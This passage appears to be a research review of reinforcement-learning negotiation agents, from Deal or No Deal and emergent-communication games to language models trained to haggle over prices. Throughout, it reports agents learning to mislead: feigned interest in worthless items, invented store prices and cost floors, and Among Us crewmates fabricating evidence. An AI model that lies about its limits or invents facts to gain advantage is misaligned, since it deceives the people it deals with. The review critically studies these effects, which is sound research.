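*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced the failures with people to the frozen training partner, a model that imitates human dialogues. Four fifths of those dialogues ended in a deal, so the model agrees to almost anything. In one simulated dialogue it accepted a division that gave it 0 points and the RL agent 8. An agent that trains with such a partner has no reason to compromise. When two copies of the standard RL agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands and averaged about 1 point each.

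The researchers then varied both the reward and the training partner. A selfish agent's reward was its own points, while a fair agent also lost three quarters of the gap between the two scores, whichever side was ahead. Each kind trained with the imitation model, a selfish RL agent or a fair RL agent. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both sides received zero. About 100 people negotiated with each of the six resulting agents.

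| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Fair | Any of the three | 5.8–6.0 | 5.6–5.9 | 5–6% |

Training against a stubborn partner roughly halved the selfish agent's failures, and people who negotiated with it earned 1.5 points more than those who negotiated with the standard agent. Two copies of it averaged 5.9 points each, compared with 1 point for two standard agents. The agent was not rewarded for what the other side earned. It learned to concede because demanding too much from a stubborn partner left it with nothing.

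The differences between the agents' own scores with people were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the tougher partner made the agent earn more. It does show that a selfish reward can lead to compromise if refusal lowers the agent's reward during training. Agents trained with the fair reward had few failures with any partner, but they could be exploited. One of them averaged 4.7 points against the standard selfish agent, which averaged 8.7.

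Chawla and colleagues did not measure honesty, but some of their printed dialogues cast doubt on the feigned-interest interpretation. In one, a standard selfish agent values two books at 3 each, two hats at 2 each and three balls at 0. It first asks for the hats and books, worth 10 points, and then for the balls and books, worth only 6, and the human walks away. This looks more like an error than a tactic, since the agent gave up valuable hats and demanded worthless balls.

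In another dialogue, the agent trained against a stubborn partner says it needs a book that is worth nothing to it, then later drops the book and ends with 9 points. This resembles the tactic Lewis and colleagues describe. But the agent also rejects an offer of all the hats and one ball and, in the same message, asks for the hats and at least one ball, which the offer already included. A demand for a worthless item can therefore come from a poor grasp of the negotiation, and a few dialogues are not enough to distinguish this from strategy.

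### Language-model self-play and the rate of false messages

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tried the same task with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already out of date as a negotiator but that they could still fine-tune. They gave it instructions but no example negotiations. In each of up to 10 rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. This method, filtered behaviour cloning, is simpler than REINFORCE but also makes successful messages more likely.

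A player's reward was X + λY, where X was the player's own points and Y was the other player's. A λ of 0 rewards only the player's own points, 1 makes the game fully cooperative, and −1 makes it purely competitive.

| Reward | Score in self-play, before → after | Score with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Both players' points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

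The cooperative scores are higher partly because they count both players' points. Under either reward, most of the improvement came from reaching more deals. In self-play, the untrained model reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and training raised this to 96.4% under the selfish reward and 91.0% under the cooperative one. When Liao and colleagues excluded failed games, further training with the selfish reward was no longer associated with higher scores against people. The model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but apparently not to bargain better.

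Dialogues grew longer under the cooperative reward, where the agents often told each other their exact item values, and shorter under the selfish reward. With the purely competitive reward, the copies developed a convention in which each submitted the division meant for the other player. This let them reach deals with one another, but in preliminary tests they failed to do so in about 95% of games with people.

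Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to try to count false and inconsistent messages. The rate fell from 27% to 6% under the selfish reward and from 24% to 4% under the cooperative one. They contrast this with an increase in lying that they say Lewis and colleagues found, though Lewis and colleagues never measured a rate of lying. They conclude that mostly honest and accurate messages can be a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict.

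The measure can't establish that conclusion because it combines lies about item values with proposals that are impossible or contradict an earlier agreement, and the untrained model made many mistakes of those last two kinds. Suppose training cut errors from 25% of messages to 2% but raised strategic lies from 2% to 4%. The total would fall from 27% to 6% even though lying had doubled. Nothing indicates that this happened, but only separate counts could rule it out. The measure would also miss an agent that feigns interest in an item through an offer without stating a false value.

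More recent studies measure deception separately from the deal's outcome. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Deal or No Deal as one of four test settings and assessed both the speaker's messages and the listener's resulting beliefs. Eight language models with seemingly harmless goals were deceptive in about 26% of their turns across the four settings. Some of the deception that researchers find in models after RL may therefore predate that training.

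Small models can now learn the negotiating skill that Liao and colleagues did not find. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model with 4 billion parameters on Deal or No Deal and five other tasks. It matched or exceeded OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 models on new scenarios in each task. Hua and colleagues wanted to correct habits that make assistants poor negotiators, such as revealing private information unprompted and conceding at the first resistance. After training, 78% of the model's opening bids as a buyer were below its target price, compared with 3% before. Such a bid need not be a lie, though it may hide how much the buyer would pay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did compare honesty before and after RL, in price bargaining, and found that models trained for their own gain became less honest. All these language models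 had learned from human text before RL, and experimenters can remove that influence only by starting with agents that have no human language.

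## Binding offers and free talk between self-interested agents

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, removed human language from the division game. Their agents were neural networks that started from random parameters and were trained without examples of human negotiation. The agents could make concrete offers, exchange initially meaningless symbols, or both. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to bargain through offers but did not use the symbols, while agents rewarded for both players' points did use them. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language can emerge only with cooperation, a conclusion that later experiments have weakened.

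### The game and its two channels

Each game starts with a random pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. The players' values are again private, this time between 0 and 10 points an item. Players A and B take turns, and A goes first. On its turn, a player can accept the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or make its own by choosing how many of each item to keep. An accepted proposal binds both players. If it includes more items than the pool contains, both get zero, as they do if time runs out.

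With a fixed limit of ten turns, A could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, forcing B to accept it or get nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore drew each game's limit at random, between 4 and 10 turns, so that neither player knew which offer would be the last.

The proposal channel shows each player the other's proposals, which are binding offers. The other channel carries strings of up to six symbols from a set of 11, which are cheap talk because they don't commit the sender to anything. When only the symbol channel is open, the players still make proposals but can't see each other's, so whoever accepts agrees to an unknown division. A player could signal a generous split while proposing to keep everything.

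The agents learned with REINFORCE over 500,000 batches of 128 games. A selfish agent's reward was its own points, and a prosocial agent's reward was the sum of both players' points.

### What the agents did with each channel

The scores below are shares of the best possible joint payoff, which requires every item to go to the agent that values it more. Each cell gives the range of the middle half of the results.

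| Reward | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.81–0.95 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Both players' points | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

Selfish agents averaged 0.75 with symbols only and 0.77 with no communication. An agent needs no negotiating skill to reach these scores. An item is worth 5 points on average to any one player and about 6.8 to whichever player values it more, so giving the whole pool to one player yields roughly 73% of the best total. This is roughly what happened, as the selfish agents proposed taking everything on every turn, and the pool went sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. Most of their messages were a single symbol repeated.

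With both channels open, selfish agents averaged 0.87. When they could see each other's proposals, each received more than half of what the full pool was worth to it, and the two shares were about equal. They also made concessions. On a scale where the whole pool is worth 1, agent A ended up with 0.24 less than it first asked for, and agent B with 0.18 less.

In one printed game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, which would have given B 38 points and A 30. A countered by demanding three peppers and four cherries, worth 52 points to A and leaving B with 21. B then dropped one cherry from its original demand, leaving A with 37 points and B with 35. Their total of 72 was close to the maximum of 77.

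Cao and colleagues call this negotiating fairly, although nothing in the reward favoured fairness. Each agent needed the other's consent, and neither knew when time would run out. When the agents trained with a fixed limit of ten turns, the average with proposals fell to 0.76 and almost every game went to the last turn. The balanced divisions therefore depended partly on the unpredictable time limit, which the experimenters had introduced to prevent last-minute ultimatums.

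Prosocial agents averaged 0.99 with symbols only, 0.95 with no communication and 0.93 with proposals only. The advantage of the symbols is small because agents that share a reward can do well with crude rules, such as letting one player take everything it values at all. The messages provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the players' hidden values from the item pool and the messages. For prosocial agents, it predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time and A's only 26% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. B described its values, and A used them to find the best division. For selfish agents, the figures were 21% for A and 25% for B.

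In another printed game, the listener, A, first proposed to keep all five cherries and the only strawberry. After B sent a string of symbols, A gave up the strawberry, which was worth 9 points to A and 10 to B. The resulting division had the highest possible total. A single example can't establish that the symbols caused the change, since A might have given up the strawberry anyway. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* cautions that a lower score with the channel closed doesn't prove that agents communicated either, because the parts of a network that handle messages may also help it learn. But an average of 0.99 is hard to explain without communication, since finding the best division requires information that neither player has alone.

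Given the full ten turns, prosocial agents apparently learned to signal their values through proposals as well as free symbols. They averaged 0.96 with proposals only, 0.95 with symbols only and 0.85 with neither.

### Knowing who the other player is

The agents described so far always played the same partner. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, either one or five of them prosocial and the rest selfish. The agent played a randomly chosen member in each batch of games, and both learned from the result. In some versions, every member had a name tag. The final tests used only the prosocial members. The table shows how much of the pool's full value a selfish agent obtained from them when only proposals were visible.

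| Selfish agent's role | Prosocial members | No name tags | Name tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Goes first | 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Goes second | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Goes second | 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Name tags helped the selfish agent find the members it could exploit, and in two of the four cases it took nearly everything. When agents could send only symbols, it took at least 97% even without name tags, perhaps because the prosocial members couldn't see what they were accepting.

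Name tags had a mixed effect for a prosocial agent. Agents developed a useful language in only one version, where the community had five prosocial members and no name tags, and the prosocial agent went first. Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags made the symbols unnecessary, since an agent could learn from the tag alone whom to trust. Even in that community, the members used the symbols differently when they talked to the same agent.

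### Why selfish agents ignore free talk

A version of the rice sale shows why selfish agents may not develop a language. The buyer would pay up to 2 dollars. The seller's reservation price is either 1.00 or 1.60, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The seller sends a free message, and the buyer then makes one final offer, either 1.10 or 1.70.

| Seller's reservation price | Buyer offers 1.10 | Buyer offers 1.70 |
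|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Buyer gains 0.90, seller 0.10 | Buyer gains 0.30, seller 0.70 |
| 1.60 | No deal | Buyer gains 0.30, seller 0.10 |

If sellers are honest and the buyer believes them, the buyer offers 1.10 to low-cost sellers and 1.70 to high-cost ones, and gains 60 cents on average. But a low-cost seller can then gain 70 cents instead of 10 by claiming to have high costs. Once low-cost sellers learn this, both types send the same message and the buyer can no longer tell them apart. Offering 1.10 then earns the buyer 45 cents on average, because half the sellers refuse, while offering 1.70 earns 30 cents. So the buyer offers 1.10 whatever the seller says.

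At that point every message earns the seller the same amount, so RL gives it no reason to connect its messages to its costs, and the buyer has no reason to listen again. High-cost sellers lose a deal worth 40 cents to the two sides together, and they can't prove they are honest because low-cost sellers can copy any message they send.

If both players are rewarded for the sum of their gains, the problem disappears. A sale by a low-cost seller is worth 1 dollar in total at either price, so the seller gains nothing by lying. A high-cost seller raises the total from zero to 40 cents by telling the truth.

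In a babbling equilibrium, messages mean nothing. Cheap talk always has such an equilibrium, even when the players have identical interests, so the failure of selfish agents to communicate in one experiment doesn't show that they had no better option. Learners that start with random symbols are particularly likely to end up babbling, because their messages carry no useful information at first. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) notes that adding a second speaker does not remove the problem, since the listener can still ignore one of them.

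In a 1982 model by the economists Crawford and Sobel, a small conflict of interest makes messages vaguer but not worthless. Cao and colleagues cite this work but take it to mean that no communication should be expected once interests differ by any finite amount. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) corrects this reading.

For example, a speaker knows a number drawn evenly from 0 to 100. The listener wants to guess it exactly, but the speaker wants the guess to be 10 too high. The listener can't trust an exact report, since the speaker would add 10. But the speaker can credibly say whether the number is above or below 30. The listener then guesses the middle of that range, which is 65 if the number is above 30 and 15 if it is below. If the number is exactly 30, the speaker would like a guess of 40, halfway between the two, and doesn't care which message it sends. For any lower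 number it prefers the guess of 15, and for any higher one 65, so it has no reason to lie. In general, if the speaker wants the guess to be b too high, the dividing line is at 50 − 2b. Once b reaches 25, there is no dividing line and the speaker can't communicate anything.

### Communication under partial competition

*Emergent Communication under Competition* tests this idea with standard RL. A sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, and the experimenters can set the angle between the targets anywhere from 0° to 180°. The sender observes its own target and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent earns more reward the closer the point is to its own target. At 0° their interests are identical, and at 180° every degree one gains is a degree the other loses.

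If the receiver has no information, its choice will be 90° away from each target on average. If it learns enough to hit its own target, its choice will miss the sender's target by the angle between the two. When the targets are 60° apart, both agents do better with honest communication than with none, but at 120° the sender does better by revealing nothing. In the experiments, communication declined as the conflict grew, but it still emerged between agents whose interests were partly opposed.

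The experimenters also separate communication from manipulation. A sender can change what the receiver does without helping it, so influence alone does not show that the two are cooperating. In a competitive game, researchers therefore have to check who benefited from a message, as well as run the listening test that Lowe and colleagues proposed.

They then returned to the negotiation game and could not reproduce the earlier result with free symbols, which is a reason for some caution about Cao and colleagues' scores for that channel. Their analysis indicates that A had a reason to hide its proposals, and that communication emerges in this game only if both players benefit from it. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate. This is strong evidence against the claim that language needs a shared reward. Overlapping interests can be enough, but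 whether interests overlap depends on details as small as the rule for ending the negotiation.

Agents that already have a language can gain even more from talking under competition. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compares pairs of negotiating agents that could talk with pairs that had to submit their allocations without talking. Conversation raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% under the most competitive conditions, and from 56.8% to 87.2% when the agents' goals were fully compatible. But the pairs without conversation also had no way to exchange proposals, so some of the gain may have come from agreeing on an allocation, and the comparison does not show that the agents were truthful about their preferences.

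### Learning to talk in a hidden-role game

Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee that agents learn to talk usefully. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) studied a version of the video game Among Us. In most of their games, four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. The crewmates don't know who the imposter is. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss it in English and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter.

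The crewmates share a goal, and the imposter's goal is directly opposed to it. Each player was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on human text but not on human games of Among Us. Sarkar and colleagues compared three ways of training the crewmates.

- Standard RL rewarded a crewmate for winning and for completing tasks, and penalised it for drifting away from ordinary language.
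- A listening signal also trained each crewmate to name the true imposter whenever the game asked for its suspicions, which happened before the discussion and after each message.
- A speaking reward was then added for messages that made the living crewmates more confident about the true imposter. If the probabilities they gave to the right player added up to 1.2 before a message and 2.0 after it, the speaker earned 0.8.

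The untrained model won less than 20% of its games. Standard RL improved on this, but its crewmates were poor at identifying the imposter. Even when they started from a model that had already learned to do so, they soon went back to voting at random. A win or loss at the end of the game gives little information about which sentence in a discussion helped, and a crewmate can vote wrongly and still win. Adding signals for both listening and speaking doubled the win rate, and most of the gain came from listening. Once the crewmates had learned to listen, they often shared their suspicions without any reward for doing so.

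This fits the account of babbling, in which speaking has no value until somebody listens. It also shows that conflict alone cannot explain Cao and colleagues' result, because these crewmates shared a goal and still learned little about discussion from the reward for winning. But the listening signal used the imposter's true identity, which the game's designers knew but the players didn't, and negotiators rarely have anyone to tell them afterwards what the other side wanted.

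The crewmates also lied, often making up evidence to persuade the others to vote against the actual imposter. The speaking reward depended on whether a message made listeners more accurate about who the imposter was, not on whether the message was true. An invented sighting that pointed to the right player could therefore earn as much as a real one, so the reward encouraged crewmates to inform others without encouraging them to be honest.

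The imposters tried to shift blame by accusing crewmates in return, and the crewmates sometimes believed them. This is weaker evidence that deception emerges from a reward for winning, because Sarkar and colleagues reversed the speaking reward for the imposters, which directly rewarded them for making crewmates less accurate. Untrained imposters also somewhat imitated how crewmates talked. Crewmates trained over several rounds against improving imposters still won 51% to 56% of their games.

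When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking, which left the imposter as the only one to speak, and everyone voted against it. This convention gave almost perfect results in the first round of training but would fail against an imposter that knew it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention from forming by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

### Shares that bind

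Binding offers also work in larger groups. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), five agents compete to form a team. Each agent has a weight of around 6, and a team needs a combined weight of at least 15 to win a fixed reward. On each turn, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If everyone in the proposed team accepts, the division is final and the agents left out get nothing. If anyone refuses, either another round begins or the game ends and all five agents get nothing.

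Bachrach and colleagues compared the results with the Shapley value, a standard of fair division from cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make enforceable agreements. Suppose the players join a team one at a time. The player whose arrival makes the team heavy enough to win is called pivotal. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which it is pivotal:

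φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over all orders of arrival, and S is the set of players who arrived before player i. The function v is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one.

A party's voting power can differ greatly from its voting weight. In a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join is always pivotal. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of one third.

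The agents trained independently, each on its own share of the reward. Averaged over thousands of games, their earnings came close to their Shapley values, including in a spatial version where they had to move to the same area to form a team. The match was poorest when some players were much more powerful than others. Strong players still earned more than weak ones, but by less than the theory predicted. To check whether the agents had failed to work out how powerful they were, Bachrach and colleagues told every agent all the Shapley values. This did not change the pattern, so the cause probably lies in the bargaining rules or in the way several agents learn at once.

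Hand-written bots did worse than the RL agents. When a bot took one agent's place, it earned 17.8% of the reward on average if it demanded shares in proportion to weight, and 18.5% if it used Shapley values. The reported average for agents in an all-RL group is 20.3%, which can't be exact, since five such shares add up to more than the whole reward. A group of five that always reaches agreement must average 20% each, however well its members bargain, so the useful finding is that the bots earned less than that. But their RL co-players had trained alongside them and may have learned their weaknesses.

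The Shapley value is fair in the sense that it pays players according to how much others need them. A player that no team needs gets nothing, and in each game the agents outside the winning team also got nothing. The agents' earnings therefore reflect bargaining power rather than concern for weaker players. Earnings also depended on position in the spatial version, where the heaviest agent's share dropped sharply when it started far from the meeting areas, because the others had time to form a team without it.

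Knowing when the game will end changes the result here, as it did in the two-player game. In the last round of a fixed-length game, an agent should accept any positive share because refusing brings zero. If two agents are splitting 7 units, the proposer can then keep 6. When another round is possible, the other agent has a reason to hold out for more.

The co-player's strategy can have a similar effect. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained agents to divide several goods at once by exchanging numerical offers. Some of their opponents lowered their demands on a fixed schedule. An opponent that starts by demanding everything and will settle for 20% at the deadline rewards an agent for waiting, and the agents learned to exploit such schedules. Other opponents played a version of tit-for-tat, making concessions in proportion to those they received.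 The agents learned to cooperate with these opponents and reached fairer divisions.

In some cases the agents obtained these divisions through threats that a rational player would not carry out, such as refusing a poor final offer when the alternative is zero. Standard game theory predicts that opponents will disregard such threats. During training, however, an opponent loses points when its offer is refused, so it can learn to make better offers without evaluating whether the refusal was rational.

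## Language models trained to bargain over a price

Language models can haggle before any RL, unlike agents that start without a language and have to discover every tactic during training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that using RL to reward profit made a language model a stronger bargainer but lowered its honesty scores. However, models without this training already misled one another, and it is unclear how much of the decline came from what the trained agents wrote and how much from the prices they demanded.

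### The game and the equal split

Buyer and seller follow the rules described earlier, with simultaneous offers and a deal at the midpoint, and have six rounds to agree.

The benchmark for a good outcome is the equal split, or Nash bargaining solution. With the rice buyer's reservation price at 2 dollars and the seller's at 1, the product of the two gains at a price of p is

(2 − p)(p − 1)

The product of the two gains is largest at $1.50, where it equals 0.25. At $1.80 the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20, and the product falls to 0.16. Selfish play alone does not lead to the equal split. Suppose both sides submit $1.80 in the last round. If the buyer bids less or the seller asks more, the deal is lost, so neither can gain by changing its own number. The same is true of every other price between $1 and $2.

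Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare prices across different goods by rescaling them so that the seller's reservation price is 0 and the buyer's is 1. In the rice example, a price of 1.80 becomes 0.8, and an equal split of the surplus is 0.5.

The experiments used ten cheap groceries and household goods. For each trial, a computer drew new reservation prices from fixed ranges. A rice seller's lay between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and a buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00, so a profitable deal was always possible. There were four information conditions:

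- Both sides know both reservation prices.
- Only the seller knows both, while the buyer knows the range from which the seller's price was drawn.
- Only the buyer knows both, while the seller knows the buyer's range.
- Each side knows its own price and the other's range.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, was given each conversation and both reservation prices. It rated the honesty of agents with private information and the credulity of agents without it.

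| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its own limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but distrustfully |
| 2 | Withholds facts, but doesn't lie or mislead | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is fairly open while pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust claims |
| 4 | Helps the other side even at its own expense | Trusts even at its own expense |

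A score of 2 is meant to be neutral, so an agent can bargain hard and keep its reservation price secret without being rated dishonest.

### Untrained models already mislead

Before any RL, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table covers the two conditions in which only one side knew both prices.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share of surplus |
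|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

All ten honesty scores are close to 1, so the typical informed agent misled its partner. The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, with scores between 2.25 and 2.69. Yet the informed side always got less than half of the surplus. Bargaining theory predicts that it would get more than half, because an agent that knows its partner's limit can hold out for a price close to it.

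Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that informed agents gave way to their partners' ambitious opening demands. A sale of bottled water between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how this could happen. The buyer could get the water elsewhere for $4.88 and knew that the seller would accept $3.03. It made the useful but false claim that most stores sold the water "for well under $4". The seller, which did not know the buyer's limit, asked for $4.75 and then $4.40. The buyer bargained as if it had no advantage, raising its bid from $3.50 to $4.10 over three rounds. The sale at $4.10 gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

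They also say that dishonesty failed to improve the informed agents' results, but the comparison shows only that these agents did worse than theory predicts. The agents might have done even worse without lying. In another trial, neither side knew the other's limit, and a bread seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 said it could not go below $2.30 when its limit was $1.32. It sold at $2.30 and took 74% of the surplus. To measure how such a claim affects the outcome, an experimenter would have to replay the negotiation with a neutral message in its place.

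### Training for profit

For the RL experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing time. The reward was the share of the surplus that the trained agent obtained:

- buyer: (v_B − p) / (v_B − v_S)
- seller: (p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S)

Here v_B and v_S are the buyer's and seller's reservation prices. A buyer who pays 1.20 for the rice in the example therefore earns 0.8. The reward is zero if there is no deal, and it has no term for honesty.

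In each training step, the model played 64 bargaining problems 16 times each. The researchers ranked the 16 attempts at each problem by result, then calculated an advantage A for each attempt by subtracting the average rank from its rank and dividing by the spread of the ranks. Training made the words in attempts with a positive A more likely and the words in the others less likely. This comparison within a group serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE.

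They tried two versions of the update. Let r be the new probability of a token (a word or part of one) divided by its probability before the current round of updates. The first version, GRPO, maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. A token from a good attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. The second, CISPO, keeps adjusting every token but caps the weight that r can give it at 5. Both versions also included a small penalty for drifting from the base model, so any change in honesty occurred despite this anchor.

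The researchers trained one agent as an informed buyer against an unchanged, uninformed seller, and another as an informed seller against an unchanged, uninformed buyer. They then compared each with the base model on identical problems.

| Trained agent | Change in price position | Change in its own reward | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
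| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

In the rice example, the trained buyers would pay about 45 cents less per kilogram. The seller trained with CISPO raised the average price to 1.025, just above what the good was worth to the buyer. That would be about 2.03 dollars for rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for 2 dollars. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement also fell by 28 percentage points, which explains why this seller earned less extra reward than the GRPO seller despite charging more.

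The untrained buyers could take a loss only by bidding above their own reservation prices, because the price never exceeds the buyer's bid. The rules allowed such bids, and the buyers made them. A simple check that rejected these bids would have prevented the losses, but not the seller's lies or hard bargaining.

### Two copies of the same learner

In the third set-up, one policy played both roles against itself in all four information conditions. It became a somewhat tougher buyer and a much tougher seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, two trained copies agreed on prices 0.15 to 0.23 higher than two untrained ones. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's changed little with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

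The copies also reached fewer deals. With CISPO, when only the buyer was informed, the pair realised 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that joint training lost up to 0.14 of the surplus. In their appendix, however, the 0.14 loss is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and the loss for self-play in the same condition is 0.08.

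The two copies' rewards add up to 1 at any price they agree on, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A policy that always made a deal would therefore average 0.5 across the two roles, which is the maximum. But in this example of naive multi-agent RL, each update rewarded only the side being trained. Training made demands that won a larger share more likely, even if more negotiations failed once both copies had learned to make them.

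### False words or greedy offers

The researchers illustrate the effect of joint training with a sale of salt worth 6.17 dollars to the buyer and 4.52 to the seller. With the base model, the buyer wrote that it hoped for "a good middle ground" and bid 6.17, its limit. The seller offered "a fair price" and asked 5.50, so they traded at 5.84. After joint training with CISPO, the opening messages were just as bland, but the buyer bid 5.50 and the seller asked 7.00. They traded in the second round at 6.50, above the buyer's limit.

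The judge rated the seller's honesty at 2 before training and 0 after. A score of 0 means an outright lie about one's limit, yet in its opening message the trained seller says only that it wants a fair price that benefits both sides. Unless its second message contained a lie, the judge seems to have marked it down for asking too much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the failure was in the offers and that the language stayed bland.

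That makes the decline in honesty harder to interpret. RL made the agents greedier, and the judge could see both their offers and their limits. If the judge treated extreme offers as dishonest, some of the decline reflects greed. Two other printed trials suggest that the judge did not always follow the scale. It gave a 0 to a rice seller that misleadingly called 2.65 dollars the market rate and described a bid above its limit as "a bit tight", but never stated a limit. It gave the water buyer a 1, the score for agents that don't technically lie, although the buyer's claim about shop prices contradicted its own instructions.

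Trained buyers' honesty scores fell by 0.20 to 0.36 points, while those of the untrained sellers they faced fell by 0.07 to 0.12. The sellers may have lied more in response to tougher buyers, or the judge may have rated everyone more harshly in tougher negotiations. The buyers' decline was considerably larger, so harsher judging is unlikely to explain all of it. Their decline also depended on details of the training. Without the ranking step, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by only 0.18, half as much as with it, and the GRPO buyer's fell by 0.30.

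A better test would have the judge rate the messages with all offers removed, or would count explicit false statements about limits, which the experimenters can check because they set the limits. For now, the most plausible reading is that RL strengthened a tendency to mislead that the model already had, and that its effect on prices was larger and more certain than its effect on truthfulness. Qwen3-8B was not one of the five models tested earlier, so their scores near 1 are not its starting point. But its honesty as a seller fell by 0.85 in one condition on a scale that ends at 0, so it must have started at 0.85 or higher. This result is still better evidence than the few Deal or No Deal dialogues that show feigned interest, because it compares rates before and after training.

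Miceli-Barone and colleagues go further and say that profitable bargaining and deception are positively correlated. The results from the five untrained models can't support this, because each model bargained with a copy of itself, and two copies sharing a surplus average about half of it each, however honest they are. When two agents were trained together, honesty and total earnings both fell, which is evidence against the claim. The correlation does hold for agents trained in one role against a partner that doesn't adapt.

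Several other features of the study limit how far the result extends. The researchers trained only one base model with RL and switched off its longer reasoning, so it could plan each message in only a few private sentences. A stronger model might lie more skilfully, or find that it could do well without lying. The goods in the main tests cost less than 5 dollars, although the published set of bargaining problems includes goods worth up to 10,000. Most importantly, agents played each game once, with no memory of earlier games. A seller who overstated its costs never met the same buyer again, so training could not teach it the value of a reputation for honesty.

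### A buyer that learned to hold out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger buyer and followed its behaviour during training. The model had 30 billion parameters and negotiated over products listed on Amazon. The seller was an unchanged copy of the same base model, and the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. In each of the 60 training steps, the buyer went through 512 negotiations. With a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, its reward was

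R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer earned 0 if there was no deal. A badly formatted reply or a bid over budget ended the game and lost the buyer 1 point, so this buyer had the protection that the buyers in the rice and salt games lacked. Some products cost the seller more than the buyer could pay, and the buyer did best to walk away from those. Unlike Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the researchers did not anchor the model to the base model.

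Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases.

1. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower bids. The base model usually opened close to its budget.
2. By about step 20, its bids had become so low that sellers refused them. The deal rate reached its lowest point and the reward stopped rising.
3. Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening bids slightly, and deals recovered.
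4. From step 30 to step 60, the opening bids fell again, but about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible still succeeded.

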